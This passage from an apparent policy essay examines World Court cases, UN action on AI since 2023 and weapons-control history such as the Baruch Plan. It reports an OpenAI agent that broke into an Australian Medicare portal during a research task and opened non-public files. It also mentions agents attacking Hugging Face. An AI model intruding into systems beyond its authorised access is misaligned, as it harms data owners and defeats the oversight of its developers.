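The Court rejected both arguments in November 1984. The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, so it could not avoid the Court's jurisdiction on three days' notice. The judges upheld jurisdiction under the optional clause by 11 votes to 5 and under the friendship treaty by 14 to 2. In January 1985 the United States announced it would take no further part in the case, and that October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the optional clause.

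The case went on without the United States, since a defendant that has consented cannot stop proceedings by staying away. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled for Nicaragua on most points. The United States had claimed to be protecting El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had allegedly armed, but the Court held that supplying weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack. It held by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua. It ordered the United States to stop and to make reparation, and left the amount to be decided later.

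The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that kept the judges from applying treaties such as the UN Charter in this case. They decided most of the claims under customary international law, which had much the same content. A state could likewise base an AI claim on customary law, without an AI treaty, if it found a customary duty that fits.

Nicaragua then turned to the Security Council. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges every member to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not carry out a judgment, the winner may go to the Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" make recommendations or decide on measures. The Council therefore does not have to act even when no member threatens a veto, and it has never ordered measures under this article.

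On 31 July 1986 the Council voted on a draft that called for full compliance with the judgment. Eleven members voted in favour, France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua returned in October, expressly under Article 94, with the same result. The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not clearly cover such votes, since Article 94 is outside Chapter VI. In November the General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions.

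The United States paid no compensation. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in early 1988, but the Iran-contra scandal and a Central American peace plan had already weakened support for it, so it is hard to establish how much the judgment contributed to that decision. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out. The new government, which depended on American aid and was under American pressure to end the case, withdrew its claim in September 1991, before the Court had decided how much the United States owed.

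Nicaragua still gained something from the case, because the judgment became a leading authority on the use of force that later claimants cite against other states. But the judgment came more than two years after Nicaragua filed, and the American obligation to pay ended in a negotiation between a superpower and a poor country. A state that won a ruling over a dangerous American AI project could reasonably expect the same treatment.

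### The Marshall Islands and the nuclear powers

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states. It relied on the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith, which the Court had recognised in its 1996 opinion. This is about as close as the Court has come to a claim that leading states were endangering everyone by racing to develop a technology.

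Six of the nine cases never began because China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not accepted the optional clause and did not consent when invited. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had to answer.

The Court dismissed those three cases in October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had neglected disarmament. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the defendants could not have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing them in particular. The country had criticised the nuclear powers in general terms at international meetings. The vote was 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case it was 8 to 8, and the president's casting vote broke the tie.

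The dissenters had the stronger argument, because a small state that had sued nine nuclear powers had made its disagreement with them clear by the time of the hearings at the latest.

 

Before filing a case, a government with a complaint about AI should send the host state a note that sets out the facts and the rule it believes the host has broken, and give the host time to reply.

The British government responded to its narrow win by replacing its declaration in February 2017, less than five months later. The new one excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and joined the case. An AI power that accepted the optional clause could set the same condition, and agree to a case about its AI programme only if its rivals also consented and joined. That would be a reasonable demand in an arms race,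 but in practice any one rival could keep them all out of court by refusing.

### Urgent orders and the war in Ukraine

Judgments take years, but the Court can issue provisional measures, urgent orders that protect the parties' rights while a case continues. The applicant must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that they face an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The Court can act very quickly. In March 1999, about a day after Germany applied, it ordered the United States to try to halt the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona still executed him within hours. In its final judgment in the case in 2001, the Court settled a long argument by holding that such orders are binding.

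Ukraine sued Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began. Russia has never accepted the optional clause, so Ukraine needed a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. It chose the Genocide Convention, whose clause on the Court has applied to Russia since the Soviet Union withdrew its reservation in 1989. Russia had justified the invasion partly by alleging that Ukraine was committing genocide in its eastern regions. Ukraine argued that the allegation was false and that the convention gave Russia no right to use force on that basis.

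On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine filed, the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented. Russia, which had stayed away from the hearing, rejected the order and continued the war.

In February 2024 the Court held that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but that the Genocide Convention did not cover Ukraine's claim that Russia's use of force was unlawful. The order to stop fighting had rested on that claim. Ukraine had been able to bring the largest war in Europe since 1945 before the Court only through an argument about genocide, and the ruling left most of the war outside the case. If a government brought an AI claim under an aviation treaty, the Court could likewise rule that the treaty did not cover it.

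### How often states obey

The refusals by Russia and the United States are the best-known cases but are not typical. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams found in 2004 that states had complied with roughly two-thirds of the Court's judgments. Also in 2004, Colter Paulson reviewed 14 final judgments given since 1987 and found problems with compliance in five but outright defiance in none. Aloysius Llamzon concluded in 2007 that states had substantially complied with almost all of the Court's decisions.

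The results differ partly because the researchers define compliance differently. After a 2002 judgment awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, Nigeria took about six years to hand it over completely, which one scholar might count as compliance and another as delay. Albania settled its debt to Britain over the Corfu Channel mines more than 40 years late.

States have also paid compensation. In 2018, within weeks of the judgment, Nicaragua paid Costa Rica about $379,000 for damage to a wetland and related costs, although it had never received compensation from the United States. In 2022 Uganda began to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, in yearly instalments, for its part in a war. Both are encouraging precedents for a country harmed by a foreign AI system, if it can get a judgment.

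States have complied less often with the court's urgent orders, called provisional measures, than with its judgments. The lawyer Matei Alexianu found in 2023 that states had complied with only about half of these orders. In her 2004 book, Constanze Schulte also found that compliance was generally good for judgments but much worse for provisional measures. This is unfortunate for AI disputes, because an order to contain a system would probably matter more than a judgment several years later.

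The overall figures are also weak evidence of how the leading AI states would behave. Many of the Court's cases concern borders and fishing grounds, often between neighbours that both wanted the dispute resolved. States that expect to refuse a judgment tend to withhold consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so the figures leave them out. An order to stop developing a technology that a great power considers vital to its security would resemble Nicaragua's case far more than the wetland case.

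### An American agent in an Australian portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its developers had asked it to research medical spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

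Documents the Australian government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news reached Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but wrote to Australia only on 10 September. It used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice the message until the next day.

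Australia does not appear to have brought an international claim over the incident, so a World Court case is hypothetical. Australia would claim that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence. It could also claim a violation of its sovereignty, but only if OpenAI's conduct legally counted as conduct of the United States, and there is no published evidence that the agent was working for the US government.

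Jurisdiction would be the first difficulty. Australia accepts the optional clause, and none of the reservations in its current declaration, made in 2002, would exclude AI, but the United States does not accept the clause. The Budapest Convention, which binds both countries, would send the dispute to the Court only if both agreed. Their trade agreement has its own panels for trade disputes. The Court could therefore hear the case only if the two countries made a special agreement to submit it, or if Australia filed it and the United States then accepted jurisdiction.

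The result depends heavily on where the company is based. If a Japanese company had run the agent, Australia could probably have sued Japan, because both countries have accepted the optional clause. Australia could not have used the clause against Britain or Canada, which exclude disputes with other Commonwealth members.

The Marshall Islands cases also suggest that Australia would need to put its legal claim to the American government before going to the Court, and be able to prove that it had done so. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but a complaint to a company does not create a dispute with its government.

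Suppose, though, that the United States consented. Australia might ask for provisional measures requiring the American government to:

- make OpenAI preserve its logs and the records of the agent's instructions;
- make it tell Australia at once about any other government systems its agents had entered;
- prevent further runs of the agent with access to outside networks until it had adequate containment;
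- report to the Court on what it had done.

In 2020 the Court ordered similar steps, telling Myanmar to preserve evidence and report regularly in a case about the Rohingya minority. Australia would have a fair chance of an order to preserve the logs, since lost evidence cannot be replaced. An order on containment would be harder to get. Australia learned of the intrusion nearly 12 weeks after it happened, and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so the judges might see no imminent risk. Evidence that similar agents were still breaking into government sites would change that.

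Australia would probably not win much in a final judgment either. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia would also have to show what the American government knew or should have known in June, when even OpenAI had not yet found the intrusion. Realistically, Australia could hope for a declaration that the United States should have required better containment and faster warnings, and perhaps an American promise to do so in future.

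If the United States refused to consent, the case would not go ahead. The Court would send Australia's application to the American government but would not add the case to its list, and the judges could not issue even an urgent order. More serious harm, such as the agent shutting down every hospital in Sydney, would make Australia's claim much stronger but would not give the Court jurisdiction. In 2006 the Court held that it could not hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claims against Rwanda, which included genocide, because Rwanda had not consented.

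If the United States consented, lost and then ignored the judgment, Australia could go to the Security Council under Article 94, but the United States would use its veto, as it did against Nicaragua. American courts might not help either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that domestic courts could not enforce a World Court judgment in favour of Mexico unless Congress passed legislation. Texas then executed the Mexican citizen in the case.

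Australia could still take countermeasures. International law allows an injured state to suspend some of its obligations towards the state responsible, in proportion to the injury, without a judgment or the Council's approval. But the injured state bears the risk that a court will later find the other state did nothing wrong. Australia relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be reluctant to take countermeasures over a statistics portal.

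Australia has more power over OpenAI, which does business there. In November 2026 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. An official review also suggested making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. According to the Information Age report, the federal police had opened no criminal investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

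## What the United Nations has done about AI since 2023

The Security Council has held four high-level meetings on AI since July 2023. It does not appear to have adopted a resolution on the subject, and no permanent member has had to veto one. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI, appointed a scientific panel and started a yearly conference. But no UN body inspects AI developers or penalises governments that fail to control them.

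### Four meetings of the Security Council

The United Kingdom called the Security Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported calls for a new UN body on AI and for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Council members mostly spoke in general terms. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to Arab News.

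The American government encouraged these discussions for a time. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. According to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, Guterres told the ministers that every delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. He was particularly worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons.

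At the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, the United States, under a new administration, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, contrasts this with the US position at the previous debate, which the United States had hosted less than a year earlier. Speakers at the third meeting covered autonomous weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks, peacekeeping and food supplies, and the institute concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus to take the subject further.

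Slovenia had suggested regular briefings on how AI affects the Security Council's work. On 31 December 2025, as its two-year term ended, it issued a statement with Denmark, Greece and France, the only permanent member to join. The four promised to keep following the subject but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes this to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

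The fourth meeting took place on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The speakers included the heads of both companies and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei asked governments to ban AI-assisted work on biological weapons, agree on how to test models, improve verification and report serious incidents internationally, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

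Responding for the American government, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that dialogue in the Council must not "drift towards global governance" and that there was no reason to pause frontier AI development (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He told the Council to leave regulation to each country, although two American companies had just asked it for international standards.

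### Where the permanent members stand

| Permanent member | Position stated in the Council |
|---|---|
| China | Wants stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (2026) |
| France | Wants an international framework for AI (2026), and wants the Council to work alongside other processes (2025) |
| Russia | Considers that Council work on AI would duplicate talks elsewhere (2025) |
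| United Kingdom | Says that protecting the public cannot be left to technology companies (2026) |
| United States | Opposes a global regulator and favours national rules, with governments sharing best practices (2026) |

China's position is closer to the American one than it sounds. A "stronger regulatory framework" could be a Chinese law that Chinese officials apply to Chinese companies. In the remarks reported from the meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not call for foreign inspectors to enter anyone's data centres. The two countries disagree more clearly over whether the UN should be involved at all.

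Russia objects to the Security Council as the forum and points instead to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and a permanent cybersecurity body that the General Assembly created in 2025. Neither can issue binding orders, so a government that wanted to avoid such orders would have good reason to prefer them to the Council.

The United States can't keep AI off the Security Council's agenda, but it can veto any substantive decision. This may be why governments have kept holding meetings but, as far as is known, have not put a draft resolution to a vote. A modest first resolution, such as one asking the secretary-general to report each year on AI incidents that cross borders, would at least show whether the United States would abstain.

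### Five gaps in the Council's preparation

The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the Council as aware of AI but "unwired" to deal with it. Its 2026 study identifies five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled attacks and other risks.
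4. It has not worked out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace, the finding it needs before it can use Chapter VII.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as preventing conflicts and monitoring sanctions.

The first gap looks the easiest to close. Nine Council members can invite a briefer without risking a veto, and Yoshua Bengio addressed the Council in September 2026. A standing invitation after each report by his UN scientific panel would make such briefings regular. Closing the fifth gap is also fairly uncontroversial, and on 2 September the Council held an informal discussion on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

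The third and fourth gaps matter more for advanced AI and are harder to close. If the Council defined in advance which kinds of AI incident threaten the peace, governments could apply that standard to OpenAI or to a Chinese developer. The United States and China both have an obvious interest in leaving the question open. None of the five proposals would create inspectors, so even if the Council closed all five gaps, it would know only what governments, companies and outside experts chose to tell it about a training run.

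### Resolutions in the General Assembly

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, a non-binding text drafted by the United States, without a vote. According to *International Organisations and AI*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, the resolution asked states and others not to use AI systems that fail to comply with human rights standards or pose unreasonable risks to human rights. It also encouraged them to monitor risks and assess impacts throughout a system's life, and to invest in safeguards, including physical security.

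In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries to build and use AI, again without a vote. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had each let the other's resolution pass. This was easier than accepting binding rules would have been, partly because both resolutions cover only non-military AI.

That December, the Assembly separately affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI, with American support and over Russian opposition. When the Assembly voted on the subject again a year later, an overwhelming majority was still in favor, but the United States, one of the two states that matter most, joined Russia in voting against.

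### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments agreed in the Pact for the Future in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China and Russia voted in favour.

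The panel's main task is to publish a yearly assessment of existing research on what AI can do, its benefits and its risks. The summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel cannot order a company to hand over test results or let its members examine a model, so it has to work with the kind of selective company data whose limits it pointed out in July. It can still produce useful findings quickly, as its verdict on the Hugging Face attack showed, but that verdict depended on what others had already investigated and published.

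The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference where governments and others can discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The co-chairs plan to write a summary, drawing possible priority actions from the thematic discussions (United Nations). Governments do not have to negotiate every word of a co-chairs' summary, but they can also say that they never agreed to it.

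The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It received the panel's preliminary report, and Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on the technology's environmental effects. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, see the panel and the Dialogue as signs of growing international convergence around human rights. Their view is too generous if it includes the United States, which had voted against appointing the panel five months earlier. The wider attendance is a better reason for optimism. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance before.

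In Geneva, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Lamanauskas expected national rules and company policies to spread across borders instead. The same week, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but not the American or Chinese governments.

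| Body | What it does about AI | Can it inspect or penalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Debates AI as a matter of peace and security | It could order sanctions or demand access under Chapter VII, but has done neither |
| General Assembly | Makes recommendations and creates new bodies | No |
| Scientific panel | Assesses existing research | No, and companies need not give it data |
| Global Dialogue | Lets governments and others compare approaches | No |
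| AI for Good Global Commission | Promotes access to AI and trust in it | No |

Technical standards may have more practical effect than any of these bodies. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. If regulators or customers later require products to pass such tests, the people who wrote them will have helped decide what counts as safe. But a standard is voluntary until someone with power over a market requires it, and a benchmark measures the model a company submits, which may not be its most dangerous one.

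### The Norway–Finland and Paris calls

After the summer's incidents, some governments began to ask for more than conferences. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office hosts. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

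The third request is the most ambitious. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). However, the appeal does not propose any right of inspection. It also leaves the thresholds undefined and is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

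Leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The states included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the Security Council's permanent members. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to a UN briefing in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

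French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November for what became the Paris Call. Leaders from Britain, Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone and several other countries took part, as did the American treasury secretary, but attending does not by itself commit a government to anything. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises in detail.

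Developers that sign agree to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, to help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to have a way of shutting them down. Evaluations will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the signatories will put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments promise to provide secure channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Existing international law leaves the question of liability largely unsettled.

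OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the seven companies at the meeting. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. Macron has since suggested that governments make acceptance of the call's principles a condition of access to their markets.

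Restricting market access is the most promising enforcement idea in either appeal, since no veto applies to it. The European Union could refuse to admit an AI product whose developer had not allowed an independent evaluation. It would need to pass a law to do this, and the United States might retaliate against what it saw as a barrier to American companies. Restricting market access also gives Europe no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally, like the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

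### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. In his speech, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The hosts' call, which he announced at the close, was more cautious and asked states to begin discussions on such a framework (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

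The proposed framework would contain common safety measures, coordinated testing, and minimum requirements for transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres said he was not assuming one model would fit every country, according to WAM (2026). He wanted governments to use comparable assessments and common terms so that they could interpret each other's safety tests.

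Many countries could use the help. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build capacity, with a goal of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

When asked, Mottley agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed a way to switch a model off. She argued that the power to end a service should be a condition of buying it. Barbados could already put such a clause in its own contracts, though a seller might refuse it to a country of fewer than 300,000 people. The clause would also not help against an agent that the government had never bought.

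It is not yet clear which governments will formally support the Bridgetown call. The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but there is no evidence that either country has committed itself, according to the Berliner Zeitung. The hosts had not planned to negotiate a text, so no government had to sign or refuse one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, leaving the deadline he set to a successor whom any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed.

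### Consensus in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Bridgetown left out military AI, which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014 in talks on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers.

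The 128 parties decide by consensus rather than by vote. The chair presents a text, and it is adopted if no party objects. Any party can therefore block a text, as only the five permanent members can in the Security Council. A government can also use this power without openly blocking the text, by saying which sentences it will not accept. The chair then has to remove them or end the conference without an agreed text.

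At the treaty's review conference in 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the parties sent the subject back to a group of experts. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The parties declared that the convention was still the right place to discuss these weapons.

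Much the same thing happened five years later, at the November 2026 conference. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November the parties agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without promising that it would be binding.

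Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, was harsher. He said that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year" while the weapons were already enabling atrocities (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

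A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps Russia and the United States in the negotiations. They build many of the weapons in question, and a treaty they reject will not bind them. But after more than a decade, the rule has not led to limits on what they build, and it has let them restrict what other parties can agree to. If about 100 of the 128 parties support a treaty, they could adopt it under a two-thirds rule, which would require 86 votes.

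Anyone who drafts the Bridgetown framework will face the same choice between having governments negotiate it by consensus and having the General Assembly adopt it by majority. Consensus would let the United States remove the independent oversight. A majority vote may keep the oversight in the text, but the United States can ignore it.

### Whether debate builds norms or delays action

The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates matter even when they end without a decision. Governments repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, as do the Assembly in resolutions and the secretary-general in reports. Over time, on this view, the repetition supplies the practice and the legal belief that customary international law requires. It also makes some positions harder to defend politically and provides wording for a later treaty.

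The legal half of this argument is weaker. Most speakers in these debates say what states should do, not what the law already requires. Custom also depends on what states do, and their practice on autonomous weapons may be moving in the opposite direction, since activists say that armies have already used drones that can strike without human control. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming can also exempt itself, and the United States has objected to international control of AI at two Council meetings in a row.

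The Norway–Finland appeal, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown proposal appeared within about nine weeks of each other, and all three call for independent evaluation of advanced models and shared reporting of serious incidents. Companies had already accepted both requests in Paris when Guterres repeated them. The most demanding idea, an institution that could enable verification, appeared only in the Norway–Finland appeal, which urged UN members to explore it. The Paris signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for cooperation, and Guterres asked for compatible national approaches.

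Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks seeking a global agreement wastes time because negotiations take years and companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. The cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

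He is probably right that national enforcement would change companies' behaviour sooner, but it is less clear that UN talks prevent such enforcement. Australia signed the Norway–Finland appeal in September and still announced plans for its own AI regulator in November. The American government rejects the UN's role, so its reluctance to constrain its AI industry has little to do with waiting for the UN.

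The charge of delay fits the autonomous weapons talks much better. A large majority of the parties say they want binding rules, yet the parties have repeatedly sent the question back to the one forum where opponents can block a treaty. The governments that want rules could negotiate among themselves, as others did over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They would get a treaty sooner, but it would not include the states whose weapons worry them most.

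## Weapons treaties and their dependence on the Security Council

States can negotiate a weapons treaty without the Security Council, appoint inspectors to check compliance, and let the members decide matters without a veto. But the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all leave compulsory sanctions to the Council, because no other body can order them. The United States tried to end this dependence in 1946, when it presented the UN with a plan for international control of nuclear weapons.

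### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission with twelve members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission. He had adapted it from the work of government consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants had concluded that inspections alone could not control nuclear technology, so an international body would have to run the dangerous parts itself.

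Baruch's version of this body, the International Atomic Development Authority, would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on nuclear explosives. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that this would also help inspectors, because dangerous work by any other organisation would be illegal and they wouldn't have to decide whether its purpose was peaceful.

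Baruch added the part about punishment. He wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He estimated that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave the Council little time to debate.

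The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. National laws would set the penalties, and the veto would still apply. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have had to destroy weapons in the first step.

Baruch's first step was just as one-sided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that his plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before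 deciding whether to keep playing.

The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because they left out international control. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

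On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report kept the ban on vetoes, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946). But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Council, where the plan went no further. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution approving the Commission's work in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

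### The veto or distrust

Historians disagree about how much the veto mattered. An official American history on a US energy department website says the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto, but it also describes mutual suspicion. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant. They cite Wallace's argument that if a state broke the treaty, the other parties could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, without asking the Council. They also think the plan faced so many other obstacles that it would have failed anyway.

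The Soviet documents support Zaidi and Dafoe. In August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials were also reluctant to give up a weapon they expected to have to themselves for years.

Distrust is the better explanation, but it is not entirely separate from the veto. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to dominate both the Authority and the Council, and the veto was its main protection against them. Baruch insisted on abolishing it, which would have left the Soviet government relying on the fairness of states it did not trust.

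Baruch's rule about who may do dangerous work would suit AI fairly well. If only an international body could lawfully train models using more than a certain amount of computing power, inspectors who found a company doing so would not have to guess what the model was for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour computing thresholds partly because computing power can be measured objectively before anyone knows what a model can do.

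International ownership would be much harder to arrange for AI than it would have been for nuclear technology in the 1940s, when governments controlled that technology and it had hardly any commercial value. AI is already a large business. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University tracked. An AI authority would have to take work away from companies that have shareholders and millions of customers.

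Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in their military value. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Unlike two nuclear rivals, which can each decide that they have enough weapons, an AI company or its government may never feel that its AI is good enough.

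The problem of who goes first would arise again in any AI treaty. If the treaty began with a full declaration of data centres, China might fear giving the United States a list of targets for export controls or sabotage. Both governments would probably want the first disclosures to be small and simultaneous.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

No later nuclear treaty has come close to establishing international ownership. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that states did not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the agency's inspections compulsory for most countries.

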